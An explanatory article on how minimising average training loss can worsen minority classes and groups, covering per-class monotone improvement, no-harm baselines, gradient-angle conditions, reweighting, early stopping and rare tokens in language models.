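# Average training loss and minority classes: what per-class improvement guarantees mean for fairness

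## What an average loss measures, and how groups are measured separately

Most machine-learning models learn by reducing their average loss, which is the mean penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions across all the training examples. Each example counts once in that mean, so a class that makes up two per cent of the data carries two per cent of the weight. A model can therefore get much worse on a rare class, or on a small demographic group, while its average loss keeps falling. Researchers on imbalanced data have documented this problem since the 1990s, as Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues recount in *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025), and it is a question of fairness when the small groups are groups of people. Some newer training methods are proven to lower the loss of every class, and some fairness methods aim to leave no group worse off, but the value of such a guarantee depends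 on what it compares.

### Loss, training and test data

A classifier takes a description of something, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries on a loan application, and returns a label from a fixed list. It usually computes a probability for each label and picks the most likely one. Developers train it on examples with known labels, using a loss, which is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Neural networks commonly use the cross-entropy loss, which *Bound to Disagree* (2026) defines as minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the true label. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

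The model's predictions depend on its parameters, often millions of numbers. Training starts from roughly random parameters and changes them in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient of the average loss, which is the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. This lowers the average loss because any short enough step at more than a right angle to a function's gradient lowers that function, as Weissmann (2026) proves in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*. Each class's loss has its own gradient, and a step that lowers the average loss can raise the loss for one class.

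Developers want a low training loss because they want good predictions on new examples, so they hold back some examples as test data. A guarantee about training loss does not by itself carry over to new data, and performance can drop much more for some groups than for others. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image model to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. On the training photographs, the model was 99.9 per cent accurate even in its worst group. On test photographs, it was 94.8 per cent accurate overall but 41.1 per cent accurate in its worst group.

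### The average as a weighted sum

Sort the training examples by class. Write ρₖ for the share of the examples that belong to class k, and Lₖ for the class loss, the mean loss per example within that class. The average loss L is then

L = ρ₁L₁ + ρ₂L₂ + … + ρ_K L_K,

where K is the number of classes. This is plain arithmetic and holds for any model. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, start from the same split, but they divide each class's total loss by the size of the whole dataset, so their per-class loss is the product ρₖLₖ. The shares stay fixed during training, so a class loss that rises under one convention rises under the other too.

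Now take 10,000 training examples, 9,800 from a majority class and 200 from a minority class. The imbalance ratio, the number of majority examples for each minority example, is 49. An untrained model that gives each label a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on both classes, and so 0.69 on average. Suppose that after some training the majority loss has fallen to 0.20 and the minority loss has risen to 1.60. The average loss is now

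0.98 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 1.60 = 0.196 + 0.032 = 0.228,

or about 0.23. It has dropped by two thirds while the minority loss has more than doubled. In terms of probabilities, the model gives the true label about 82 per cent on a typical majority example and about 20 per cent on a typical minority example, where it used to give 50 per cent on both. With equal weights the two class losses would average 0.90, which is worse than before training.

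Because the average weights each class's loss by its share of the data, a fall of 0.01 in the majority loss outweighs any rise of less than 0.49 in the minority loss. In this example, the majority's improvement would have offset a minority loss as high as 24.7.

A model can lower the average further without using its inputs. If it gives every example a 98 per cent probability of belonging to the majority, its majority loss is 0.02, its minority loss is 3.91, and its average loss is 0.10. Such a model always answers "majority" and is 98 per cent accurate. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the real-world example of a predictor that forecasts no traffic death for anyone next year. It would be highly accurate for any given individual but useless for assessing the risk.

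A model trained on real data does use its inputs, but the same input can mean different things in different populations. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) gives the example of college admission tests. If applicants from the majority hire tutors, sit the test several times and report only their best score, a given score is weaker evidence of ability for them than for a minority applicant who sat it once. A single classifier that cannot fit both populations will fit the larger one, because errors there add more to the total loss.

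Bachoc and colleagues prove that if the minority's part of the loss has small enough slopes and curvature, every point where training on all the data could settle is close, in parameter space, to a point where training on the majority alone could settle. In an image task with a minority of about 3 per cent, they trained a network on the majority only and then continued training it on all the data. The parameters of the two resulting models differed by 0.6 per cent, and that difference contained whatever the second model had learned specifically about the minority.

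The minority loss rises at first, rather than just falling slowly, because the majority's gradient dominates the first training steps. Francazi and colleagues call this early deterioration the minority initial drop.

### Classes, demographic groups and combinations

A class is a label that the model predicts. A group is a set of examples that share some attribute, such as sex or skin type, sometimes in combination with the label. A hospital could sort the same patients into sick and healthy (classes), into women and men (demographic groups), or into the four combinations of these, such as sick women. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats these as versions of one problem. The weighted sum above applies to any of them as long as every example falls into exactly one set.

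The choice of split still matters a great deal. Sagawa and colleagues divided CelebA into four groups by hair colour and sex together. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs, or 0.9 per cent, and the largest had 44 per cent. A model could do well on blond people as a whole and on men as a whole and still fail on blond men. A class loss is itself an average over everybody with that label, so poor results on a small group can have little effect on it, just as poor results on a small class can have little effect on the average for the whole dataset. A proof about every class therefore gives no assurance about demographic groups, unless the method treats those groups as its classes.

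### Measures of performance by class and group

People mostly judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of all examples that it labels correctly. The recall of a class is the share of that class's members that the model labels correctly. Accuracy splits up by class in the same way as the loss. For two classes, *Mind your prevalence!* expresses it as the sum of each class's recall multiplied by that class's share of the examples. Balanced accuracy weights the classes equally, so it is the plain average of their recalls. Worst-class accuracy is the lowest recall of any class, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group. The gap is the difference in performance between the group where the model does best and the group where it does worst.

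Class losses do not determine how many examples a model labels correctly, so the example also assumes that the partly trained model correctly labels 9,702 of the 9,800 majority examples and 40 of the 200 minority examples. The untrained model guesses. The two classes are the only groups here, so worst-class and worst-group accuracy are the same, and both equal minority recall for all three models.

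| Model | Average loss | Majority recall | Minority recall | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.69 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Partly trained | 0.23 | 99% | 20% | 97.4% | 59.5% | 79 |
| Always "majority" | 0.10 | 100% | 0% | 98% | 50% | 100 |

The useless model has the highest accuracy, ahead of one that finds 40 minority examples. Its balanced accuracy, however, is no better than guessing. But balanced accuracy is still an average, so it can rise while minority recall falls. Between the first row and the second, minority recall falls by 30 points, but balanced accuracy rises by 9.5 because majority recall rises by 49. Grandini, Bagli and Visani (2020), in *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification*, give an example with four classes and 1,550 examples in which accuracy is 0.689 and balanced accuracy is 0.615. Comparing the two figures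 doesn't reveal that the model correctly classifies only 5 of the 62 examples in the smallest class.

Worst-class accuracy does reflect the fall from 50 to 20 per cent, but it leaves out everything else, including what gets worse when it is raised. Suppose a fourth model has a recall of 90 per cent on both classes. It finds 180 of the 200 minority examples, but it also labels 980 majority examples as "minority", so its precision, the share of its "minority" labels that are correct, is only 16 per cent. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets and found a similar trade-off between worst-group accuracy and the lowest precision.

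The worst group can also change from one model to another. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) points out that the data determines which group is smallest, while the worst group depends on the model, so the two are usually but not always the same. Worst-group accuracy can therefore rise while a particular group's accuracy falls, as long as that group does not become the new worst. Worst-group accuracy also tends to drop as the number of groups grows, because the lowest of many noisy estimates is likely to be low partly by chance. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) therefore proposes looking at the three worst groups.

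The gap is the easiest of these measures to misread. The untrained model has a gap of zero because it performs equally badly for every group, and a developer can shrink a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other, which critics call levelling down. With more than two groups, the gap can shrink even when the worst-off group does worse, as Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) observe in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*. If three groups have losses of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, and a new model changes these to 0.20, 0.20 and 0.55, the gap narrows from 0.40 to 0.35 although the worst-off group's loss has risen.

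In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) study disaggregated evaluation, which means scoring each group separately. They show that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently across groups whose data differ. If one group of patients contains more borderline cases, for example, any predictor will make more mistakes on it. A gap between groups is therefore a reason to look for a cause, but it does not by itself show that the model is at fault.

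### Two claims of monotone improvement

A quantity is monotone if it only ever moves in one direction. In this field "monotone improvement" can stand for either of two claims.

One guarantee, per-class monotone decrease, is that no training step raises the loss of any class: for every class k and every step t, the loss Lₖ is no higher after step t + 1 than after step t. Francazi and colleagues study this property, which compares a model with its own earlier state.

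The other is about the finished model. The no-harm condition requires that a new model has no higher loss than a baseline model on any group. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, use a model trained only to minimise average loss as the baseline. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, use a cruder default, such as a constant prediction. The choice of baseline can change which group counts as harmed. Compared with the untrained model, the partly trained model in the example harms the minority (1.60 against 0.69). Compared with the constant 98 per cent prediction, it helps the minority (1.60 against 3.91) and harms the majority (0.20 against 0.02).

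In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that helps at least one party and hurts none. Here, that means lowering at least one group's loss without raising any other group's. Neither of the two comparisons just made is a Pareto improvement. A model is Pareto efficient when the developer could not have chosen another model that improves on it in this way. Martinez and colleagues note that minimising any weighted sum of group losses, with all weights positive, yields a Pareto efficient model. If another available model lowered one group's loss and raised nobody's, its weighted sum would be lower still, which contradicts the minimum. The plain average is one of these weighted sums, so a model that truly minimised it would be Pareto efficient however badly it served the minority.

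Per-class monotone decrease and the no-harm condition are logically independent, meaning neither implies the other. Suppose the baseline model has a loss of 0.10 on the majority class and 0.40 on the minority class. If a new method lowers both losses from 0.69 to 0.50 without either ever rising, and then stalls, it satisfies per-class monotone decrease, but both classes have higher losses than under the baseline. In another run, the minority loss climbs to 1.60 before falling to 0.30, and the majority loss ends at 0.10. That run violates per-class monotone decrease, but its final model meets the no-harm condition and is a Pareto improvement on the baseline.

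By itself, a proof that no training step raises any class's loss guarantees only that each class ends up no worse off than under the untrained model, which nobody would have used. The proof also covers only losses on the training data, while the people a model affects have a stake in its predictions on new cases and in how those compare with the predictions of the system it replaces.

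## A classifier trained on 60 animals for each vehicle

An experiment by Francazi and colleagues shows the minority initial drop clearly. They used CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, and merged the six animal categories (birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses) into one class and the four vehicle categories (aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks) into another. They trained the classifier on 30,000 animal images but only 500 vehicle images, an imbalance ratio of 60, and tested it on 600 images of each class.

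The small network had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and a final layer that turns the results into a score for each class. The researchers trained it with cross-entropy loss and full-batch gradient descent, which calculates the gradient over all the training images before every step. They tried a range of step sizes and kept the one with the best balanced accuracy on separate images, so a poorly chosen step size does not explain the result.

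After the first pass through the data, a single step in full-batch training, recall was 1 for animals and 0 for vehicles. Random guessing would have identified half of the vehicles. Vehicle recall was still 0 after about 200 steps. Balanced accuracy on the test images took about 2,200 steps to reach 70 per cent and peaked at 73.3 per cent in a run of 3,500 steps. The initial drop in recall also appeared when the researchers calculated each step from a small random batch of images, as most developers do, and in a version with ten classes, the largest with 5,000 images and the smallest with about 50.

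### Why a step can raise the minority loss

The average loss is the sum of a majority part and a minority part, so its gradient is also a sum. Write g_maj and g_min for the two classes' contributions to the gradient. A training step of size η moves the parameters by −η(g_min + g_maj). When the step is small, the resulting change in the minority's part of the loss is approximately the dot product of g_min with that movement:

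−η g_min · (g_min + g_maj) = −η(‖g_min‖² + ‖g_min‖‖g_maj‖ cos α).

Here ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient and α is the angle between the two. The first term in the bracket comes from the minority's own gradient, and it always pushes the minority loss down. The second comes from the majority's gradient. It helps the minority if the angle is below 90 degrees and hurts it if the angle is larger. The minority loss rises when the harm exceeds the help, which happens when

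cos α < −‖g_min‖ / ‖g_maj‖.

The same calculation for the majority gives the condition cos α < −‖g_maj‖ / ‖g_min‖. A cosine is never below −1, so a small step cannot raise the loss of the class with the longer gradient. The class with the shorter gradient has less and less protection as the lengths diverge:

| Majority gradient length ÷ minority gradient length | Minority loss rises if the angle is above |
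|---|---|
| 1 | 180° (never) |
| 2 | 120° |
| 7 | 98.2° |
| 60 | 91.0° |
| 100 | 90.6° |

Suppose the vehicle gradient has length 1, the animal gradient has length 60, and the angle between them is 100 degrees. The vehicles' part of the average loss rises by about 9.4η, while the animals' part falls by about 3,590η. Dividing by each class's share of the data shows that the loss per vehicle image rises by about a sixth as much as the loss per animal image falls. The average loss falls almost as fast as it would if there were no vehicles.

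Taking smaller steps makes each rise smaller but does not turn it into a fall. Francazi and colleagues prove that gradient descent makes progress on both classes if the angle stays on the safe side of the condition throughout training and the steps are small enough. They also use a simple bowl-shaped loss to show that any general guarantee needs this condition. Even when the angle is safe, the step size their proof allows shrinks roughly with the square of the length ratio. For two gradients at right angles, it is about 1,800 times smaller at a ratio of 60 than at a ratio of 1.

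In the animal experiment, both conditions for the problem are present at the start of training. Each class's gradient is a sum over its examples, and an untrained network responds to all images in much the same way, so with 60 times as many images, the animal gradient is about 60 times as long as the vehicle gradient.

The angle is wide for a related reason. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If all the weights start at zero, it gives both labels a probability of one half. Each image then moves the weights in proportion to its pixel values, towards "animal" if it shows an animal and the opposite way if it shows a vehicle. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is therefore exactly minus the cosine of the angle between the average animal image and the average vehicle image. If the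 pixel values are positive brightnesses, the two average images look much alike, so the gradients point in nearly opposite directions. A change in the weights that makes "animal" more likely for one picture then makes it more likely for nearly all of them, including vehicles.

Angles measured in a more realistic network are less extreme. *Class-Specific Branch Attention for Mitigating Gradient Interference under Class Imbalance* (2026) reports an average cosine of −0.077 between class gradients, with a standard deviation of 0.331, in an imbalanced image task with several classes. The strongest conflicts tended to be between a majority class and a minority class. A cosine of −0.077 is an angle of about 94 degrees, so a majority gradient 13 times as long as the minority's would be enough to raise the minority loss. For a pair one standard deviation below the average, a gradient 2.5 times as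 long would be enough.

### Why the minority recovers

With cross-entropy loss, each example pushes the network's output towards its true label with a strength of one minus the probability the network gives that label. At the start, every image pushes with a strength of about 0.5, so the 30,000 animals push towards "animal" with a total strength of about 15,000, and the 500 vehicles push towards "vehicle" with a total of about 250. As the network shifts towards "animal", each animal pushes less and each vehicle pushes more. Once the network gives every image a probability of 60/61 of being an animal, each animal pushes with a strength of 1/61 and each vehicle with a strength of 60/61. Both totals are then about 492, so they cancel.

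The network is then making a constant prediction, like the model that always answers "majority", and the vehicle loss has risen from 0.69 to 4.11. At this point the network can lower the average loss only by telling the images apart, and the vehicles now have as much influence on that as the animals do.

There is good evidence that networks pass through a stage like this. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) studies the best answer a model can give while ignoring its input, which it calls the optimal constant solution. For a classifier, this means predicting each label at the rate at which it occurs in the training data. The paper proves that a simplified network, with only linear operations and an adjustable constant added to its inputs, learns this solution first if the data has a certain symmetry. Experiments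 showed the same early stage in convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 images. The stage could appear even without the adjustable constant, because similarities between inputs can have the same effect. People who learned a categorisation task over three days also relied on the overall frequencies early on.

Class size therefore matters less as training goes on. Francazi and colleagues found that the ratio of gradient lengths roughly follows the imbalance ratio early in training but not later. Bachoc and colleagues, who trained larger networks on CIFAR-10, also saw minority accuracy lag at first and then catch up. How long this takes depends partly on the imbalance.

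### The same effect in 1991

Researchers knew about the early rise in minority loss three decades before it got its current name. In *An Improved Algorithm for Neural Network Classification of Imbalanced Training Sets* (1991), Anand, Mehrotra and colleagues studied why networks learned slowly when one of two classes was much larger. They plotted each class's mean squared error separately. In the first few steps, the larger class's error fell quickly while the smaller class's error rose considerably. The smaller class's error then fell very slowly.

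Their explanation already contains both parts of the angle condition. For a network with one hidden layer and positive inputs, they prove that in the first step all examples of one class change any given weight in one direction and all examples of the other class change it in the opposite direction, so the angle between the two class gradients is more than 90 degrees. They also show that, for random starting weights, the expected squared lengths of the gradients are roughly proportional to the squares of the class sizes. The sum of the two gradients is then almost the same as the larger class's gradient.

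One of their tests shows how drastic the first step could be. The network had to separate 25 points in the middle of a square from 600 points around them. Its target output for the smaller class was 0.9, so outputting 0 for all 25 points would give a mean squared error of 0.81 on them, while outputting 0.5, as a guess would, would give 0.16. After one step, the smaller class's error was 0.49 with a step size of 0.01, 0.79 with 0.03, and 0.8096 with 0.055, which is almost exactly the error from outputting 0 for the whole class.

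Anand and colleagues proposed moving the weights in a direction that bisects the angle α between the two classes' downhill directions. This direction is α/2 from each of them, which is less than 90 degrees unless the two gradients are exactly opposed, so a small enough step lowers the error of both classes. They tried two step lengths, one based on the average length of the two class gradients and the other on the length of the ordinary gradient. They compared these with ordinary training on three tasks: the square, recognising the vowel in "hid" among eleven vowel sounds, and telling one species of iris from two others. The table gives the average number of steps over five runs until few or no errors remained.

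| Task | Smaller class | Larger class | Ordinary training | Bisecting, average length | Bisecting, ordinary length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 25 | 600 | 26,027 | 287 | 313 |
| Vowel sounds | 45 | 450 | 2,140 | 233 | 166 |
| Iris species | 50 | 100 | 1,438 | 316 | 305 |

The extra calculation took about 2 milliseconds per step on the vowel task, where each step lasted about 4 seconds, so using fewer steps also took less time.

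The largest of these gains are partly due to the step size. In one run on the square, with a step size of 0.01 for both methods, ordinary training took 43,755 steps, 377 times as many as the 116 the bisecting direction took. When the researchers tried other step sizes for ordinary training from the same starting point, 0.055 reduced the count to 5,416, still 47 times as many as the bisecting direction took without tuning. Step sizes above 0.055 slowed ordinary training down again.

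Recovery in these experiments was also slow for a reason that matters less today. With squared error and the output function that Anand and colleagues used, an example has very little influence when the network is confidently wrong about it. The first step made the network confidently wrong about the whole smaller class, which weakened the signal that could have corrected it. With cross-entropy, an example has the most influence when the network is confidently wrong about it. The classifier in the later experiment still took a long time to learn the vehicles, so the weak signal cannot be the only reason.

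The journal version (Anand, Mehrotra and colleagues, 1993) has the same title and gives the same account of the rising error. The 1991 report also mentions that, with more than two classes, the average error per example could be small while the network still misclassified most of one class or another. Francazi and colleagues later extended the bisecting direction to any number of classes and proved when it lowers every class's loss.

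### Gradient length and class size

The angle condition depends only on the lengths of the two gradients and the angle between them. Class size matters because it affects the lengths, and anything else that makes one class's gradient much longer can have the same effect. Francazi and colleagues give the example of a class that is harder to learn. If it keeps producing larger gradients than another class of equal size, the two can compete in the same way.

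This helps to explain why the imbalance ratio is an unreliable predictor of the drop. Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (*On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, 2026) trained networks on 30 imbalanced two-class datasets, mostly tables of numbers rather than images. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. The majority's recall reached at least 99 per cent within three passes through the data. On most of the datasets, the minority loss rose before it fell, and the minority's recall on the training data dropped to zero. On three balanced datasets made from the iris measurements, the losses of both classes fell at about the same rate.

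A few of the imbalanced datasets did not follow the pattern. In one, the network learned both classes equally fast even though there were 110 majority examples for each minority example. The classes in that dataset were very well separated, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 1 means fully distinct clusters. The simple classifier described above may explain why. If the average inputs of two classes point in opposite directions, which is possible when inputs can be negative, their gradients point the same way, so a step that helps one class also helps the other.

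The number of minority examples also seemed to matter. A protein dataset with a ratio of 111 but more than 1,290 minority examples avoided the early collapse, although the network still learned the minority more slowly. A dataset with a ratio of 36 but only 7 minority examples showed the collapse. The angle condition does not explain this, since it involves the ratio and not the count. One possible reason is that Mustapha and colleagues trained on small batches. With 7 minority examples, most batches contain none, so the network takes many steps in a row on the majority alone. The datasets also differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the count.

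Although these results show that Adam does not prevent the drop, the choice of training method still matters. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) finds that, in an idealised setting, the majority-dominated phase lengthens as the minority shrinks, but less steeply with Adam-like rescaling than with plain gradient descent.

### Reweighting and early stopping

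An obvious remedy is reweighting, which multiplies the loss of each example by a number that is larger for rarer classes. If one class is ten times smaller than the other, multiplying its losses by ten makes its gradient ten times longer, so the two classes start out with gradients of similar length.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) tested this in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, using four digits from MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals. Two of the digits had 100 training images each and the other two had 10. In ordinary training, the majority loss dropped quickly, while the minority loss rose at first and stayed higher afterwards. The network could tell the two majority digits apart by step 40 and majority digits from minority digits by step 150, but it could not tell the two minority digits apart until step 183. With reweighting, the losses of both groups fell together,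 and by step 70 the network had improved about equally on all four digits. Accuracy on new images of the minority digits also improved much earlier than in ordinary training.

Earlier studies had found, however, that reweighting makes little difference to a large network's final accuracy on rare classes if training continues long enough. Reweighting helps mainly when developers stop early, before the network has fitted all its training data. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built a simplified model to explain why. The model gives each training image its own list of freely adjustable numbers, which replaces everything the network does with the image, and computes the class scores from that list. With squared error and very small starting values, the model's equations have an exact solution.

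In this solution, the model learns three kinds of distinction, each on its own timetable: between majority classes, between the majority and the minority, and between minority classes. The more of the variation in the labels a distinction accounts for, the sooner the model learns it. If half the classes are majorities and R is the imbalance ratio, the learning times are in the proportions

1/√R : √(2/(R + 1)) : 1.

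For R = 10 these are 0.32, 0.43 and 1. The delay between the first and the last, divided by the first, is √R − 1. This is 2.2 for R = 10 and 6.7 for R = 60, and it grows without limit as R increases. If the weights are inversely proportional to the square root of each class's frequency, this relative delay is 0.13 for R = 10 and never exceeds √2 − 1, or about 0.41, for any R.

The model ends up in the same place with or without reweighting. It has enough parameters to fit every label exactly, and once every example's loss is zero, the weights on those losses make no difference. Reweighting changes only the order in which the model learns things, so most of its benefit is lost unless training stops early.

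The model predicts the order of learning correctly, but not the timing. In the model, the second distinction takes 1.3 times as long to learn as the first and the third takes 3.2 times as long, whereas in the experiment they took about 3.8 and 4.6 times as long. More importantly, the minority loss never rises in the exact solution, because each distinction moves steadily towards its target. Every example in the model has its own adjustable numbers, so the model leaves out the main source of conflict in a real network, where a change that suits one image also affects the others. The model accounts for the delay in learning the minority, but the angle condition is still needed to explain why the minority loss rises before it falls.

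Zhao and Thrampoulidis also varied which digits were rare. When 0 and 1 were the minority and 2 and 3 the majority, the reweighted network classified the minority digits correctly from the start. When they swapped the roles but kept the class sizes and weights the same, the network learned the minority digits later, probably because 2 and 3 are harder to tell apart. Reweighting sped up learning of the minority digits in every combination they tried, but weights that depend only on class sizes cannot correct for differences in difficulty.

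## Rare classes and rare words are learned late

A minority class's loss may fall at every training step and still take several times as long as the majority's to reach a useful level. In a task with two or ten classes, this delay barely affects the average loss. In language models, where most classes are rare, it also slows the fall in average loss, so researchers have looked closely at which training methods it affects least.

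### The solution that fits only the majority

Bachoc and colleagues call a model a "stereotypical predictor" if it has settled where training on the majority alone would lead, and a "representative predictor" if it has settled where training on all the data would lead. They show that the two lie close together. At the majority-only solution, the majority's gradient is zero. At a distance r from that point, the gradient's length is at least roughly hr, where h is the smallest curvature of the majority's part of the loss. Training on all the data settles where the majority's and minority's gradients cancel, so if the minority's gradient is never longer than τ, that point is at most about τ/h from the majority-only solution. The theorem gives a limit of 4τ/h because it allows for curvature that varies from place to place.

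In linear regression, the two solutions are closest when the minority is small and its examples vary little, while the majority's examples vary a lot in every direction.

The theorem assumes that the majority's loss has curvature in every direction around its solutions. Large networks usually have some flat directions, along which the loss doesn't change. A small penalty on the parameters generally restores the curvature, but Bachoc and colleagues trained their networks without one, so their experiments illustrate the theorem but don't strictly meet its assumption.

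They also prove that a small step that lowers the average loss can raise the majority's loss only within 2τ/h of a point where the majority's gradient is zero. Training therefore lowers the majority's loss along most of its path, and only near the end does it start to raise that loss in order to lower the minority's. By then the total gradient is small, so the steps are small, and this last short stretch can take much of the training time.

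In their one-parameter example, the majority's part of the loss is x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0. The minority's part is w(x − c)²/2, which is lowest at x = c. The minority's weight, w, is small. The sum is lowest at x = wc/(1 + w), or about 0.0099c when w is 0.01. Training starts at x = −2c with a step size of 0.01. The first step moves x by about 0.02c, but a step from x = 0 moves it by only 0.0001c.

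Training reaches the majority-only solution after about 525 steps when w is 0.01, 759 when w is 0.001, and 990 when w is 0.0001. In each case, closing 90 per cent of the remaining distance takes about 230 more steps, and closing 99 per cent takes about 460 more. The minority's loss falls throughout because x always moves towards c. However, when w is 0.01, only about 0.002 per cent of the total fall in the average loss happens after the majority-only solution.

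The example understates the problem in two ways. First, its single parameter cannot fit both groups, so even the full solution lowers the minority's loss by only 2 per cent compared with the majority-only solution. A network with millions of parameters can fit both, so the minority has much more to gain from further training. Second, the catch-up time in the example hardly depends on w, because the curvature of the majority's loss mainly determines it, whereas in real networks the delay grows with the imbalance.

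### Extra training on images and income data

Bachoc and colleagues measured the delay by counting the passes through the data until overall training accuracy reached a threshold, and the total passes until the minority's accuracy reached the same threshold. They divided the difference by the first number. A result of 100 per cent means the minority needed twice as many passes.

Bachoc and colleagues kept 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs in each of nine classes and cut the tenth to 50, 500, 1,500 or 4,000. With 50, a ResNet18 network recognised almost none of the minority class's training images for about 60 passes. The table gives the extra training they found with a threshold of 90 per cent, averaged over three runs; there was none with 4,000 images.

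| Network | Parameters (millions) | 50 images | 500 images | 1,500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.5 | 450% | 275% | 166% |
| SqueezeNet | 0.7 | 270% | 203% | 150% |
| VGG11 | 9 | 291% | 171% | 114% |
| ResNet18 | 11 | 292% | 164% | 113% |
| VGG19 | 20 | 280% | 152% | 112% |
| ResNet50 | 25 | 157% | 86% | 68% |
| ResNet101 | 42 | 145% | 90% | 64% |

Larger networks tended to need less extra training, but VGG19 needed far more than ResNet50 despite being almost as large. The percentages are relative to each network's own speed. VGG19 learned the minority class sooner than ResNet50, and its percentage is higher only because it was even further ahead in reaching 90 per cent overall. With a threshold of 99 per cent, the 50-image class needed between 34 and 70 per cent extra training.

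In the other two experiments, the minority was not a class. One used the Adult data, a standard set of census records, to predict whether a person has a high income. The minority was high-income women, who made up 3 per cent of the training data, and the majority was everyone else. Accuracy on these women took 416 per cent more training to reach 90 per cent. The other experiment trained ResNet18 to distinguish highways from rivers in satellite photographs. The minority was the roughly 3 per cent of images that were unusually blue, and these took 45 per cent more training.

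The CIFAR-10 class with 1,500 images also makes up about 3 per cent of its training data, and ResNet18 needed 113 per cent more training to learn it. So three minorities with about the same share of the data had delays of 45, 113 and 416 per cent. The tasks differ in many ways, and the income model was a different kind of network, but a group's share of the data is a poor guide to how long a model will take to learn it.

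Bachoc and colleagues found a similar delay when they trained XGBoost, which builds a model by adding decision trees one after another, on the income data. As trees were added, accuracy on high-income women in the training data rose from 55 to 85 per cent. On new data, accuracy for this group rose from 53 to 60 per cent by the second of eight checkpoints and then stopped improving, while overall accuracy fell from 86.8 to 85.8 per cent. Most of the extra training improved predictions only for women in the training data, a problem that large image models also have.

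### When to stop training

Another experiment by Bachoc and colleagues shows that an ordinary stopping rule, based on overall training accuracy, can end training before the rare class is well learned. They trained ResNet18 to tell cars from trucks, with cars cut to about 3 per cent of the images. They stopped one run when overall training accuracy exceeded 99 per cent, which took 100 passes through the data. They continued another until accuracy on cars exceeded 99 per cent, which took 140 passes and left cars with a much lower loss. A third run, which they deliberately steered through the majority-only solution, took 600 passes to reach the same accuracy on cars.

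A network with an overall accuracy of 99 per cent could still misclassify a third of the cars if cars make up 3 per cent of the examples. Stopping training when the average loss levels off has the same weakness, because the average levels off once the network has learned the majority.

If the minority is a class, developers already have the labels, so they can easily track each class's loss and stop training when the slowest class's loss has levelled off. They cannot do this if the minority is a group that the data does not record, such as bluish photographs. Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training for such cases. But the XGBoost result suggests that longer training can raise a group's training accuracy without much improving accuracy on new members of the group, and developers can only check this if they have test data for that group.

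### Next-word prediction as classification

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. This is a classification task with one class for each token in the model's vocabulary. The main experiment in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Milligan and colleagues, 2024) has 50,608 classes.

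Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the kth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. With a vocabulary of that size, the ten most common tokens would make up about a quarter of a text. The tokens after the thousandth would each occur less than once in 11,000 tokens, but together would make up about a third of the text. Kunstner and colleagues call this heavy-tailed class imbalance. A two-class model can fail on its rare class and still have a low average loss, but a language model that fails on rare tokens cannot, because together they make up too much of the text.

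Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT2-Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia articles and sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. With plain gradient descent on random batches, the loss on the most common tokens fell quickly, but the loss on the rarest group fell little or not at all in 15,000 steps. With Adam, every group's loss fell. Lezane and colleagues ran a similar experiment and tracked the rarest 5 per cent of tokens. With Adam, the loss on these tokens rose sharply and then fell, much like the minority initial drop. With plain gradient descent, it rose throughout the experiment while the loss on the other tokens fell steadily.

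Class imbalance was the common factor in further tests. Kunstner and colleagues added 10,240 artificial classes with five images each to the MNIST digits, so that rare classes made up half the data. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, though it eventually learned those classes in a much longer run. On a subset of ImageNet, a large photo collection, plain gradient descent and Adam did about equally well when the classes were the same size, but Adam did better when their sizes followed Zipf's law. The difference also appeared when each step used all the training data, so small batches that miss the rare classes can't be the whole explanation.

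### Why Adam is less affected

Kunstner and colleagues explain the difference with a deliberately simple model in which each class k has its own parameter wₖ and its own loss wₖ²/2. The average loss weights each class by its frequency πₖ. The gradient for wₖ is then πₖwₖ, so with a step size of α, plain gradient descent gives

wₖ after t steps = (1 − απₖ)ᵗ × wₖ at the start.

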